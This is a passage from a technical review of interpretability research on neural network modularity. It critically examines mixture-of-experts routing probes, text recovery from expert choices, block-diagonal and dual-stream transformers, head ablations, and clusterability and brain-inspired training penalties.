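They conclude that the readable part is a temporary control signal, and that each layer's experts turn unreadable content into the control signal for the next layer. The 99% mainly confirms that the split is correct, since the readable part determines the scores. The 35% supports the idea that the signal changes between layers, but their description of it as almost no information is too strong, because probes on small random sets of coordinates scored only about 1 to 4%.

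The unreadable part's ability to predict the next expert is weaker evidence for the handover, because it also predicts the current expert with 67% accuracy, although it can't influence that choice. The two parts evidently vary together. The unreadable part also has 15 times as many dimensions as the other part in Qwen3 and 89 times as many in gpt-oss-20b. Probing an equal number of dimensions sampled from each part would make a fairer comparison.

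The readable part contained much less information about language, token identity and position than the unreadable part, especially in the middle layers. This fits the common finding that these properties explain middle-layer routing poorly. However, the unreadable part's larger size could again account for some of the difference.

### Whether sequences of experts are pure

Ye and colleagues accept that single experts handle mixed collections of tokens, much as Lasy and colleagues found, but they argue that a sequence of experts over several layers, which they call a path, has one meaning. In Qwen3, for example, a colon followed visibly different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes, or marked a type in code.

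They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and recorded each token's path, the sequence of top-ranked experts in layers 8 to 16. One group of tokens with identical paths contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. Another contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning.

Defining groups this finely almost guarantees that they will be pure. Nine layers of 32 experts allow 32⁹ (about 3.5 × 10¹³) paths, or about 3.5 million for each token in the sample. If tokens took paths at random, only one or two pairs among the 10 million tokens would match on average. Tokens that match in all nine layers must usually have very similar vectors, and such tokens tend to have related meanings.

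The researchers' own comparison confirms that purity isn't special to routing. They sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each layer, using the readable part of each token's vector, the unreadable part or the whole vector, and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters at all nine layers. In all three cases, automated scoring rated at least 95% of the groups interpretable.

The groups did differ in how varied their tokens were. Ten tokens sampled from a group included, on average, 4.3 different tokens when groups were based on the readable part, 1.1 when based on the unreadable part and 1.4 when based on the whole vector. Groups based on the unreadable part therefore mostly repeated one token, while those based on the readable part contained different words with a similar role. This is good evidence that the router's directions discard much of a word's surface form. Repeating the test with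 random sets of 32 directions would show whether any subspace that small does the same.

For an engineer, the main problem with paths is that a concept may not be confined to one of them. A group can contain only medical words even if thousands of other groups also contain medical words, and the experiment doesn't measure how many do. An engineer also can't delete a single path by deleting its experts, because each expert lies on 1/32 of all possible paths, or about 1.1 × 10¹² of them.

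### How many bits a set of choices can carry

The number of possible paths also shows how much information routing can carry. A model usually picks several experts per layer, and choosing k out of N without regard to order gives at most

$$\log_2\binom{N}{k}\ \text{bits}$$

There are about 1.4 × 10¹² possible sets of 8 experts out of 128, so each choice can carry up to 40.4 bits. Over the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is about 1,940 bits per token, while identifying one token from the model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits. As with a narrow layer, real activity won't reach this upper limit, because some sets are much more common than others and the choices in neighbouring layers are related.

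Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, measured how far a real model's expert choices fall short of the maximum information they could carry. For gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, that maximum is 363 bits per token. Accounting for how often each set of experts occurs reduces it to 206 bits, and the true figure is lower still because the layers are correlated. But 206 bits is almost twelve times what it takes to identify a token in this model's vocabulary, so the choices could identify the token and also carry a good deal of information about its context.

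### Recovering text from expert choices

To test whether routing choices identify the text, Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text in passages of 32 tokens. They recorded which four experts each layer chose for each token, without the scores or the order. A small network trained to predict a token from the choices made for it in all 24 layers was right 63.1% of the time on new text. A transformer given the choices for the whole passage was right 91.2% of the time.

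Some of the improvement from 63% to 91% probably comes from the predictability of English, since the transformer can use neighbouring tokens to fill gaps. The attacker also needs many examples of text paired with expert choices from the same kind of model, and the main results use choices from every layer. Nuriyev and Kulp haven't systematically tested much longer passages, but they still recommend protecting records of expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

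This result is compatible with the finding that the router's readable part carries little information about token identity in the middle layers. That part carries more in the earliest and final layers, and weak clues from 24 layers add up. The full set of routing choices is therefore often enough to reconstruct the sentence, even though an expert's label may refer only to brand names or punctuation.

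### Reading the type of reasoning

Routing also reveals something about what a model is doing with the text. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) collected 330 worked solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B to mathematics problems. They used a language model to label each of about 79,000 segments as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion, then trained linear probes to predict the label at a single token.

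| Information given to the probe | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common label) | 0.096 |
| Router scores, best layer | 0.608 |
| Router scores, nine layers | 0.659 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.658 |

These probes used the scores of all 128 experts, which contain more information than the list of chosen experts. A probe given only how often each expert in four layers was chosen during a segment scored 0.701 on new solutions from the same dataset and 0.561 on other kinds of problems. Predicting whole segments is easier, so these two scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

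The labels can be partly predicted from the words alone. On whole segments, router scores reached 0.709, compared with 0.624 for the model's input embeddings and 0.566 for word frequencies. Routing therefore carries some information beyond the wording, but less than the table alone suggests. One language model produced all the labels, and nobody checked how often people would agree with them.

In *Beyond the Trace*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) defined 64 directions in a model's internal state, with names such as "caution" and "constraint", and predicted the reading on each direction from expert use in three layers. Averaged over a whole solution, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.69 to 0.86 with the true readings, depending on the model and its settings. For predictions from a single token's routing, the correlation was 0.42 to 0.48.

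Much of this information is also available from the written solution. After removing the variation that word counts and length could explain, Chen and colleagues found that routing accounted for about 8% of what remained. When they swapped the routing records of different attempts at the same question, the figure fell to between 1% and 1.5%, so the effect is real but small. Routing may still be useful to a monitor because a running model produces it anyway, with almost no extra computation.

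### Why a label doesn't predict the effect of removal

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng also intervened on the experts they had associated with each type of reasoning. In a test on 100 problems, switching off "reflection" experts made a model's solutions 5% longer, though one might expect it to stop the model from rechecking its answers. Switching off 200 "planning" experts made the solutions 22% shorter.

However, the model didn't stop planning. In a related model, the researchers rewound solutions to points after the first answer and let the model continue with and without its planning experts. With them, its next plan was to try another approach in 23 cases and to finish in 23. Without them, it was to try another approach in 11 cases and to finish in 68. The label correctly described when these experts were active but was a poor guide to the effect of removing them.

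Such effects are hard to predict partly because changing one expert alters the vectors that later routers receive. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced active experts in up to three layers of two models and measured the change in the model's preference between two answers. In Qwen3.6, a standard method that estimates this change from derivatives had an average error of 0.055. The error fell to 0.0002 when the researchers forced later layers to keep their original experts. The average size of the effect was still 91% of normal, so changes in later routing caused nearly all of the prediction error but only a small part of the typical effect.

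If the engineer deletes the expert labelled "medical text", the drop in medical accuracy will reflect both the missing output and every change in routing that follows. An expert choice shows only that a token's vector fell within a certain region at one layer, and that region usually contains several subjects. The engineer also can't assume that the deletion removed medical information from the model's routing, because the choices in the other 47 layers may still be enough to identify the medical words.

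## Networks divided into weakly connected blocks

A router chooses which weights to use for each token, and its choices reveal a lot about the text. A designer can do without a router by deciding before training which parts of a layer may exchange information and permanently removing the other connections.

### What a block-diagonal matrix forbids

Take a layer that turns 512 numbers into 512 others. If every output can depend on every input, the weight matrix has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. Suppose the designer divides the 512 numbers into 8 blocks of 64 and keeps only the weights that connect a block to itself. That leaves 8 × 64 × 64 = 32,768 weights, an eighth of the total. They form squares along the diagonal of the matrix, which is why mathematicians call it block-diagonal. Each block b now has its own calculation:

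$$y_b = W_b\,x_b, \qquad b = 1,\dots,8$$

No change to the numbers in block 3 can alter what this layer computes in block 5, so features in different blocks can't interfere within this layer, much like features in different experts of a toy MoE model.

The matrix does not restrict connections within a block. As in any narrow layer, a block's 64 numbers can represent many more than 64 features in superposition. If there is no activation function between the block and the next matrix, the network can also mix these numbers as freely as a low-rank adapter can mix its latents.

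Two blocks can also compute the same concept if both receive the information they need. Removing one of them would then change little.

A single dense layer elsewhere mixes everything again. Imagine two blocks of one number each, with medicine (m) in one and law (l) in the other. A dense layer can turn (m, l) into

$$\left(\frac{m+l}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{m-l}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

A block-diagonal layer after that keeps the two blocks separate, but each already carries both subjects. LayerNorm can have a similar effect because it normally acts on the whole width, so a large activation in one block rescales all the others. If a designer removes every such route, the result is eight separate networks whose outputs are combined only at the end. They can't detect a combination such as "medical and legal" if the two subjects are in different blocks.

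### Two subnetworks that need to share one bit

Removing connections gives a network structural modularity, meaning it has densely wired groups with few links between them. The designer wants functional modularity, in which the groups do different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether structural modularity produces functional modularity.

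The researchers built a network from two subnetworks of 100 neurons each. Every neuron connected to every other neuron in its subnetwork, and the researchers could set the number of connections between the subnetworks from 1 to 10,000 in each direction. Each subnetwork received its own image of a handwritten digit for five time steps. If both digits were odd or both were even, the network had to output the digit shown to one particular subnetwork, and otherwise the digit shown to the other. Each subnetwork made a prediction, and the network used the more confident one as its answer.

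This task strongly favours specialization because each subnetwork can recognize its own digit and needs only one bit from the other subnetwork, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- **Retraining through a bottleneck.** They put a layer of five neurons between each subnetwork and its output, trained the network on the main task, and froze it. They then retrained only the final weights to recognize one of the digits. Without the narrow layer, this worked very well even for subnetworks with random, untrained recurrent weights, so it revealed nothing about what training had produced.
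- **Weight masks.** They froze all the weights and searched for the 5% that together best recognized one digit. The measure is the share of those weights that belong to each subnetwork.
- **Correlation.** They compared a subnetwork's activations for pairs of inputs that shared one digit and differed in the other. If the subnetwork handles only the shared digit, its activations should barely change.

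Each method gives a number M(n, k) for how closely subnetwork n is tied to digit k. The specialization score compares a subnetwork's own digit with the other one:

$$\frac{M(n,\text{own})-M(n,\text{other})}{M(n,\text{own})+M(n,\text{other})}$$

A subnetwork tied equally to both digits scores 0, and one tied only to its own digit scores 1. On the retraining measure, the practical maximum is about 0.82, because guessing gets the other digit right a tenth of the time.

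For structural modularity they used Q, a standard measure of how many connections fall within groups compared with a random network. If p is the fraction of possible connections between the subnetworks that exist, then

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

With two equal groups, Q ranges from 0 when the network is fully connected to 0.5 when there are no connections between the groups. The connection counts in the table follow from this formula.

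| Connections in each direction | Q | Functional specialization |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | none expected, since the network has no separate groups |
| about 1,760 | 0.35 | little or none is possible |
| about 1,110 | 0.40 | weight-mask score starts to rise substantially |
| about 100 | 0.49 | the other two scores start to rise |
| 1 | 0.4999 | high on all three measures |

A network's wiring can therefore look clearly modular while both halves work on both digits. The result is more convincing because three quite different measures agree and every network performed the main task well. Béna and Goodman point out that the subnetworks had to share only a single bit, which may be why specialization needed such sparse connections. A task that required more communication might shift the threshold.

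A rough calculation suggests why 100 connections are too many. Identifying one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits. A single low-noise number can carry 6.6 bits, and the subnetworks use each connection several times, so even one connection could in principle transmit the digit's identity. Since the subnetworks could share this information at any of these levels of connectivity, specialization when connections are few must arise because training doesn't produce an efficient enough code or doesn't require one.

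### What changes with resources, task and timing

Béna and Goodman (2025) replaced the weight masks with an ablation test in a longer version of the work, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They trained a new readout to recognize the digits from both modules together, then blanked out one module and measured the loss of accuracy. Because the readout is new, the test shows where the digits are easiest to read, which may differ from what the network's own answer depends on. They also corrected all the scores for chance. In networks with 25 neurons per module, specialization was still weak at values of Q above 0.4.

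Scarce resources encouraged specialization, but which resource mattered depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between modules was decisive. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered more, and the modules specialized only when each was too small to recognize both digits alone. The second case is closer to a language model, where every block can usually read the whole residual stream. This result suggests that training would put little pressure on a large model with spare capacity in every block to divide subjects among its blocks.

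Specialization also depended on the task. It fell when the two digits were often the same, because recognizing one then gave a lot of information about the other. It rose when the modules received different sets of letters. Medicine and biology are much more closely related than two random digits, so they are probably harder to separate.

The output design had a less obvious effect. With separate outputs, one module often learned to recognize both digits and make all the decisions, while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is also a division of labour, though it scores low on their measures of specialization. Someone who expects each block to handle one subject could miss a division by role in the same way.

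Specialization also changed while the network was running. With unchanging images and many connections, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed low. With noisy images, each time step brought new information worth sharing, and specialization continued to fall. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random moments. If only one digit was visible, the module meant for the other digit began to specialize in the visible one, and did so faster with more connections. A label based on one moment could therefore be wrong a few steps later. All these networks are tiny, and Béna and Goodman suggest that such a simple setup may prevent some specialization from emerging.

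Similar mixing appears in other recurrent networks. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025), networks had to maintain two independent memories. Their neurons responded to mixtures of both unless training also minimized the information shared by two groups of neurons.

### Named modules and hidden ones

Designers have also tried giving each module a name and a role. In 2016, Andreas and colleagues described neural module networks, which answer questions about images by assembling small networks for steps such as finding or counting objects. The layout follows the structure of the question, so it looks like an explanation of the answer. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in 2020 and found that the modules' intermediate outputs often differed from what their names implied, even though the networks answered accurately. The outputs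 matched the names more closely when training supervised them as well as the final answers. A named module, like a labelled concept score, has a designated place in the calculation, but training only on final answers doesn't ensure that it performs the step it is named for.

Later research, which Béna and Goodman review, found that even networks that develop specialized modules don't always recombine them to solve new problems, although such recombination is one of the main reasons for wanting modules.

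Conversely, a network can have separate functions without any visible modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for a double dissociation, a standard test in neuroscience. The test requires that damage to one part impair task A but spare task B, and that damage to another part do the reverse.

The researchers trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and compared two that share no obvious computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They then looked for separate parts at three levels: sets of neurons, sets of perpendicular directions after a rotation, and sets of directions that needn't be perpendicular. The table gives the strength of the double dissociation in networks with two different activation functions.

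| Parts to remove | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions that needn't be perpendicular | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the neurons that seemed specialized impaired the other task so much that no dissociation remained. Even searching for the best division of the neurons raised the score only to 0.08. But after a rotation, the researchers found directions they could remove with much more selective effects. Béna and Goodman also used tanh neurons, and their measures treated each subnetwork as a unit, so they could have missed functions that were separate but spread across both subnetworks.

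Saha and colleagues found similar separations between content and style in pretrained vision models, and between grammar and meaning in pretrained language models. They evaluated these by checking which inputs lie close together in each subspace, which is weaker evidence than ablation. The method also needs examples of both functions in advance, so an inspector couldn't use it to find an unknown function.

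### Two streams and several ways to mix attention heads

In a transformer, attention is a natural place for blocks. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which decides how much to copy from each earlier token. Every head works on its own slice of the vector, but ordinary weight matrices before and after the heads mix the slices. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, restricted this mixing and also divided the residual stream into a sum of two parts:

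$$x = x_t + x_e$$

The token stream x_t begins as the vectors for the input tokens, and only attention layers write to it. The context stream x_e begins at zero, and only feed-forward layers write to it. Each head's content can pass through one of three kinds of matrix, here with the weight counts for 8 heads of 64 numbers:

- Independent mixing uses a block-diagonal matrix with 32,768 weights, so heads exchange nothing at that step.
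- Kronecker mixing adds up whole heads, each multiplied by a single number. It needs only 8 × 8 = 64 weights, which a person can read as a table of how strongly each head feeds into each other head.
- Dense mixing uses all 262,144 weights.

In Kronecker mixing, the new content of head k is

$$y_k = \sum_{h=1}^{8} w_{kh}\,x_h$$

Kronecker mixing can move information between heads, which independent mixing can't do, but it can't rearrange the numbers within a head, which independent mixing can. It therefore isn't simply a looser version of independent mixing, and Kerce and Fox are wrong to present a hierarchy in which Kronecker mixing can approximate anything that independent mixing can do.

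The researchers trained small models on school materials in mathematics, science and reading. (The paper gives their size as 29 million parameters in one place and about 23 million in another.)

| Attention | Feed-forward layers | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

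The 8% increase in loss usually quoted for independent mixing applies only when the feed-forward layers have blocks too. These percentages look small because loss is the logarithm of perplexity. An increase in loss from 2.42 to 2.62 raises perplexity by about 22%, and an increase from 2.42 to 2.48 raises it by about 6%. All four models also had two streams. In a separate comparison, using two streams instead of one raised loss by about another 3%.

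Even in the most restricted model, information can pass between blocks. Dense matrices still determine which tokens each head attends to, and they take as input both streams from all the heads. A head can copy content only from its own slice, but any other slice can influence which token it copies from.

Information also leaks between the streams. Feed-forward layers read the sum of both streams, so they can copy a token's identity into the context stream. Attention copies content only from the token stream, but the context helps determine which tokens it selects, so the token stream picks up information about context. One version of the model keeps context out of the token stream by never updating that stream after the input. The token stream is then pure by construction, since it contains only the original token vectors, but it isn't exclusive, because the context stream can still hold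 copies of the same information. This version had practically the same loss as the one that updates both streams (2.66 and 2.67).

Kerce and Fox removed each stream in turn from a trained model to check that the two do different jobs. Loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. This shows that the model uses both streams, and the token stream more, but two streams with largely overlapping contents could produce a similar pattern.

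### What the sharpening test measures

A head normally divides its attention among several tokens. Kerce and Fox tested whether their models depend on this blending by multiplying the attention scores by a factor α before the softmax:

$$A_\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

QKᵀ contains the raw scores and d_h is the size of a head. If two tokens have scores of 1.0 and 0.8, they normally receive 55% and 45% of the attention. With α = 16, they receive 96% and 4%, so the head copies almost entirely from one token. The researchers made this change without retraining the models.

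| Attention mixing | Normal loss | Loss at α = 16 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.80 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Kronecker | 1.84 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Independent | 1.87 | 2.38 | 27% |

Kerce and Fox interpret the lack of a collapse as evidence that the models learned discrete algorithms, which select particular tokens instead of blending many. This interpretation is plausible for all three models, although the 20% increase in the dense model's loss corresponds to about 43% higher perplexity.

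The test gives little evidence about whether concepts are confined to particular heads. The dense model also passed, and the model with independent heads did worst, though one would expect it to do best if the test measured confinement. Sharpening changes how many tokens a head copies from but not what the copied numbers represent, so a head could copy from a single token and still copy a vector in which ten concepts overlap.

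Kerce and Fox suggest that the Kronecker model is robust because other heads can compensate through the mixing weights when one head selects the wrong token. This explanation counts against exclusivity, since the same kind of compensation could preserve a concept after an engineer removes a head to eliminate it.

They also report that the model with independent heads developed specialists. One head attended most to the right noun for 48.3% of pronouns, compared with 25 to 30% for heads in the dense model. The gap is much smaller in a companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026). Its favoured design, which combines a frozen token stream, independent attention heads and dense feed-forward layers, also reached 48.3%, but the best head in a standard transformer reached 46.9%. The favoured design's best heads were easier to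 find, because the top five were all in the same two layers. But the ability was spread over more heads, with 12 right more than 30% of the time, compared with 7 in the standard model.

### Removing heads

The companion paper also tests localization more directly with an ablation. Kerce and Fox identified heads whose attention depended on a word's position and switched them off. They then measured whether the model still attended more to the noun that made sense. For example, in "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", "it" should refer to the key. If separate heads handle position and meaning, this preference should survive.

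They report the damage as Cohen's d, the change divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value near zero means little damage.

| Model | Loss | Heads removed | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.81 | 3 | −0.30 |
| Independent attention, dense feed-forward layers | 1.91 | 7 | −0.16 |
| Independent attention and feed-forward layers | 2.10 | 5 | −0.67 |

The model with the most blocks had the most entangled functions. Kerce and Fox attribute this to constraints so tight that the heads couldn't coordinate. Perhaps the few useful heads then had to handle both position and meaning.

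The favoured design's good result on Cohen's d is also weaker than it looks, because it came partly from the design's small initial preference for the sensible noun. That preference fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of 86%, while the most divided model's fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068, a loss of 66%.

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, asked whether the architecture alone prevents the compensation known as the hydra effect. Kerce compared two small models with the same frozen token stream and the same gates that can turn heads down. One was also trained with an extra loss that required every layer to predict the next token. Removing two heads that track names and other entities lowered the probability of correct capitalization by 11.4% in the model with the extra loss, but by only 2.1% in the other.

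So separate streams and gates didn't stop the second model from compensating. The extra loss seems to have made individual heads matter more, but the evidence is weak. The capitalization test had only 8 cases, and a chart in the same paper gives the two effects as 2.7% and 0.7%. The paper's largest ratio, 23 times, comes from 50 sentences with ambiguous pronouns, where removing the heads slightly improved the answers. The average effect was 1.15%, with a 95% interval from −0.38% to 3.12%, so it could be zero.

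According to the same chart, removing the entity heads from the model without the extra loss changed its answers about gender by 3.3%, more than it changed capitalization. In the model with the extra loss, removing them changed the answers about gender by only 0.2%. If larger tests confirm this pattern, the extra loss made those heads purer as well as more necessary. But both models had the same divided architecture, so the improvement would come from the training objective, not the divisions.

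## Training penalties that favour modular weights

In Kerce's small transformers, an extra training loss seemed to separate functions better than the divided architecture did. Some researchers rely on the loss alone. They leave every connection available but add a cost for connections between groups:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \times (\text{cost of links between groups})$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the penalty on a link between two groups adds 0.005 to the loss. Training tends to keep the link if removing it would raise the prediction loss by more than 0.005, and to weaken it otherwise. A penalized network therefore keeps its most useful links between groups, which are the ones an inspector most needs to know about. A block-diagonal matrix allows no links between groups, however useful they would be.

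Penalties are attractive partly because dividing a network's neurons into modules after training hasn't worked well. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) reported that such methods had very limited success.

### Measuring how easily a network comes apart

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. The neurons are its points, and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. To score a division of the neurons into k clusters, they use the normalized cut, or n-cut:

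$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

W is the total strength of the links from cluster X_i to the rest of the network, and vol is the sum of the link strengths of every neuron in the cluster. Each internal link counts twice in vol, once for each neuron it connects. If a cluster's internal links total 3 and its outgoing links total 2, then vol is 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, and the cluster adds 2/8 to the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that crosses its boundary, so a lower n-cut means a more modular network.

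A few large weights among many small ones can also lower the score, however they are arranged. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the trained network with the shuffled versions.

The researchers divided each network into 12 clusters. Untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, meaning that about 86% of a typical cluster's link strength left the cluster. After the researchers trained the networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and pruned 90% of the weights, the average n-cut was 8.88, or 74%. Shuffling the weights raised it to 9.18. Training had produced some modularity, but most of the link strength still crossed between clusters.

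To turn the measure into a penalty, Filan and colleagues used the eigenvalues of a matrix called the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A). A contains the link strengths, and D contains each neuron's total. The matrix has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected piece of the network, and a small k-th eigenvalue means that the network would almost fall into k pieces. The researchers added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, μ, to the loss:

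$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.1\,(\mu_2+\mu_3+\mu_4)$$

Computing eigenvalues was slow, so the tests of the penalty used networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The table gives averages over ten networks.

| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
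| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut without reducing accuracy, but shuffling the weights lowered it further, so the improvement came from the mix of large and small weights rather than their arrangement. With pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut by 1.60, but it also lowered the shuffled networks' n-cut by 1.12, so the arrangement of the weights accounts for only about a third of the improvement. The error rate of the pruned networks rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, although Filan and colleagues write that little accuracy is lost.

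### High scores without separate concepts

These scores depend only on the weights, so they can't show whether a cluster recognizes anything in particular. For example, dropout switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting, and it wasn't designed to produce modules. Yet *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this research, found that dropout made networks more modular. The paper notes that one might expect the opposite, because each neuron has to draw on many others in case some are off.

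The table compares dropout with two common penalties on weight size, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares). The results are for the larger networks after pruning. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

| Training | MNIST n-cut | After shuffling | Fashion-MNIST n-cut | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.88 | 9.18 | 8.69 | 9.03 |
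| Dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 8.11 | 9.13 |
| L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 9.94 | 4.59 |
| L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 8.52 | 8.75 |

Dropout gave by far the largest gain over the shuffled networks, about three times that of ordinary training, though L2 matched dropout on MNIST when judged by the n-cut alone. Before pruning, however, both weight penalties lowered the n-cut more than dropout did. Among small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, only those trained with L2 and left unpruned consistently beat the shuffled networks.

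Two other experiments by Filan and colleagues show even more clearly that a network can score as modular without having learned meaningful concepts. In one, networks memorized 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. There were no concepts to learn, yet after pruning the n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 after shuffling, and all ten networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled versions. They were about as modular as the networks that had learned to recognize clothing.

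In the other, the researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random before training. They multiplied the starting weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6, then trained as usual. On MNIST, the n-cut after pruning fell from 8.88 to 5.75, with almost no change in accuracy. Because the tags had no meaning, the modular wiring began as an arbitrary division of the neurons.

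The score is somewhat related to the task, though. When each image contained two unrelated digits side by side and the network had to add them (keeping only the last digit of the sum), the n-cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled networks. When both halves always showed the same digit, the gap was only 0.11. Separate calculations evidently encourage separate wiring, but, as with Béna and Goodman's two-part networks, we can't safely infer separate calculations from separate wiring.

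### Lowering the penalty by rescaling

A network can also reduce some penalties without changing what it computes. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged.

Suppose a penalty charges for the length of links, and information reaches a neuron over a long link that costs 10 per unit of weight and leaves over a short link that costs 1. If both weights are 1, the total cost is 11. Training can shrink the long link to a weight a and enlarge the short one to 1/a:

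$$\text{cost}(a) = 10a + \frac{1}{a}, \qquad \text{lowest at } a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

The weights are then 0.32 and 3.16, and the penalty has fallen by 43% to about 6.3. The same information still travels over the long link, but someone who judged links by their weights would now think that link unimportant.

Even with rescaling, moving the parts of the calculation closer together still lowers the penalty, because the lowest possible penalty would be 2 if both links were short. But the reduction is smaller than the designer intended, and the measured modularity overstates the change.

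Filan and colleagues noticed that their eigenvalue penalty would encourage rescaling, because weights near zero are easy to cut. They therefore rescaled each hidden neuron after every training step so that the vector of its incoming weights and offset had length √2. This prevents a network from lowering the penalty by rescaling individual neurons, but not from getting around the penalty in other ways, such as computing the same concept in two clusters.

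### Placing neurons in space

The charge for long links comes from brain-inspired modular training. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, point out that long connections in a brain take up energy, space and time, while an ordinary artificial network has no notion of distance. Their method works in three steps:

1. Give every neuron a position. Neurons in the same layer form a row, and the rows lie one above another.
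2. Add to the loss the length of each link times the absolute value of its weight.
3. Every 200 training steps, take the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and swap each one with whichever neuron in its row reduces the total cost most.

Leaving out a similar term for the offsets, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}|, \qquad d_{jk} = |x_j-x_k| + y$$

where x is a neuron's position in its row and y is the distance between rows. In the experiments on formulas, a link straight to the next row had a length of 0.1, and one across the full width had a length of about 2.1. Swapping two neurons along with their links doesn't change what the network computes, but it can get training out of arrangements that gradual changes to the weights can't improve.

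Accuracy on easy tasks barely changed. It stayed at 100% on three classification and algebra tasks and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on MNIST. Errors in fitting three sets of formulas rose by factors of 1.3, 8 and 11, though they remained low. In the published version, Liu and colleagues also computed Q, the measure that Béna and Goodman used, and brain-inspired training gave the highest value on every test problem. *Growing Brains* (2023) applies the same penalty to recurrent networks, with the neurons on a two-dimensional grid.

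When networks were trained on formulas, the modules often matched parts of the calculation that people can name. When one output depended only on x₂ and x₄ and another only on x₁ and x₃, the network split into two separate parts. When three outputs shared the terms x₁², x₂² and x₃², one layer had only three active neurons, one for each term.

Other tasks produced visibly separate modules that did not each handle a separate sub-task. A network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 developed three modules. Removing one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Each module probably supplies part of the evidence for every answer. Liu and colleagues instead compare the modules to majority voting, but if each module could answer alone, the other two would usually still give the right answer after one was removed.

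Liu and colleagues looked in a two-layer transformer for neurons encoding the slope of a line, which the model had to infer from an example. Several neurons correlated with the slope, but no single neuron determined it. Pairs of neurons encoded it together non-linearly, so labelling neurons individually would have missed part of the encoding.

The diagrams that make these networks look clean can also mislead. They draw every weight as a line whose thickness depends on the weight's size, and Liu and colleagues explain that the graphs look sparse because very thin lines are invisible. Unlike a transformer trained with almost all its weights set to zero, a penalized network may still use those links. In one small formula task the invisible links mattered little, because removing small weights harmed the network less than it harmed one trained with an L1 penalty. That check would be worth repeating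 for each network, especially if its activation function allows rescaling. The formula networks used SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that allows rescaling only approximately.

### Whether circuits become smaller

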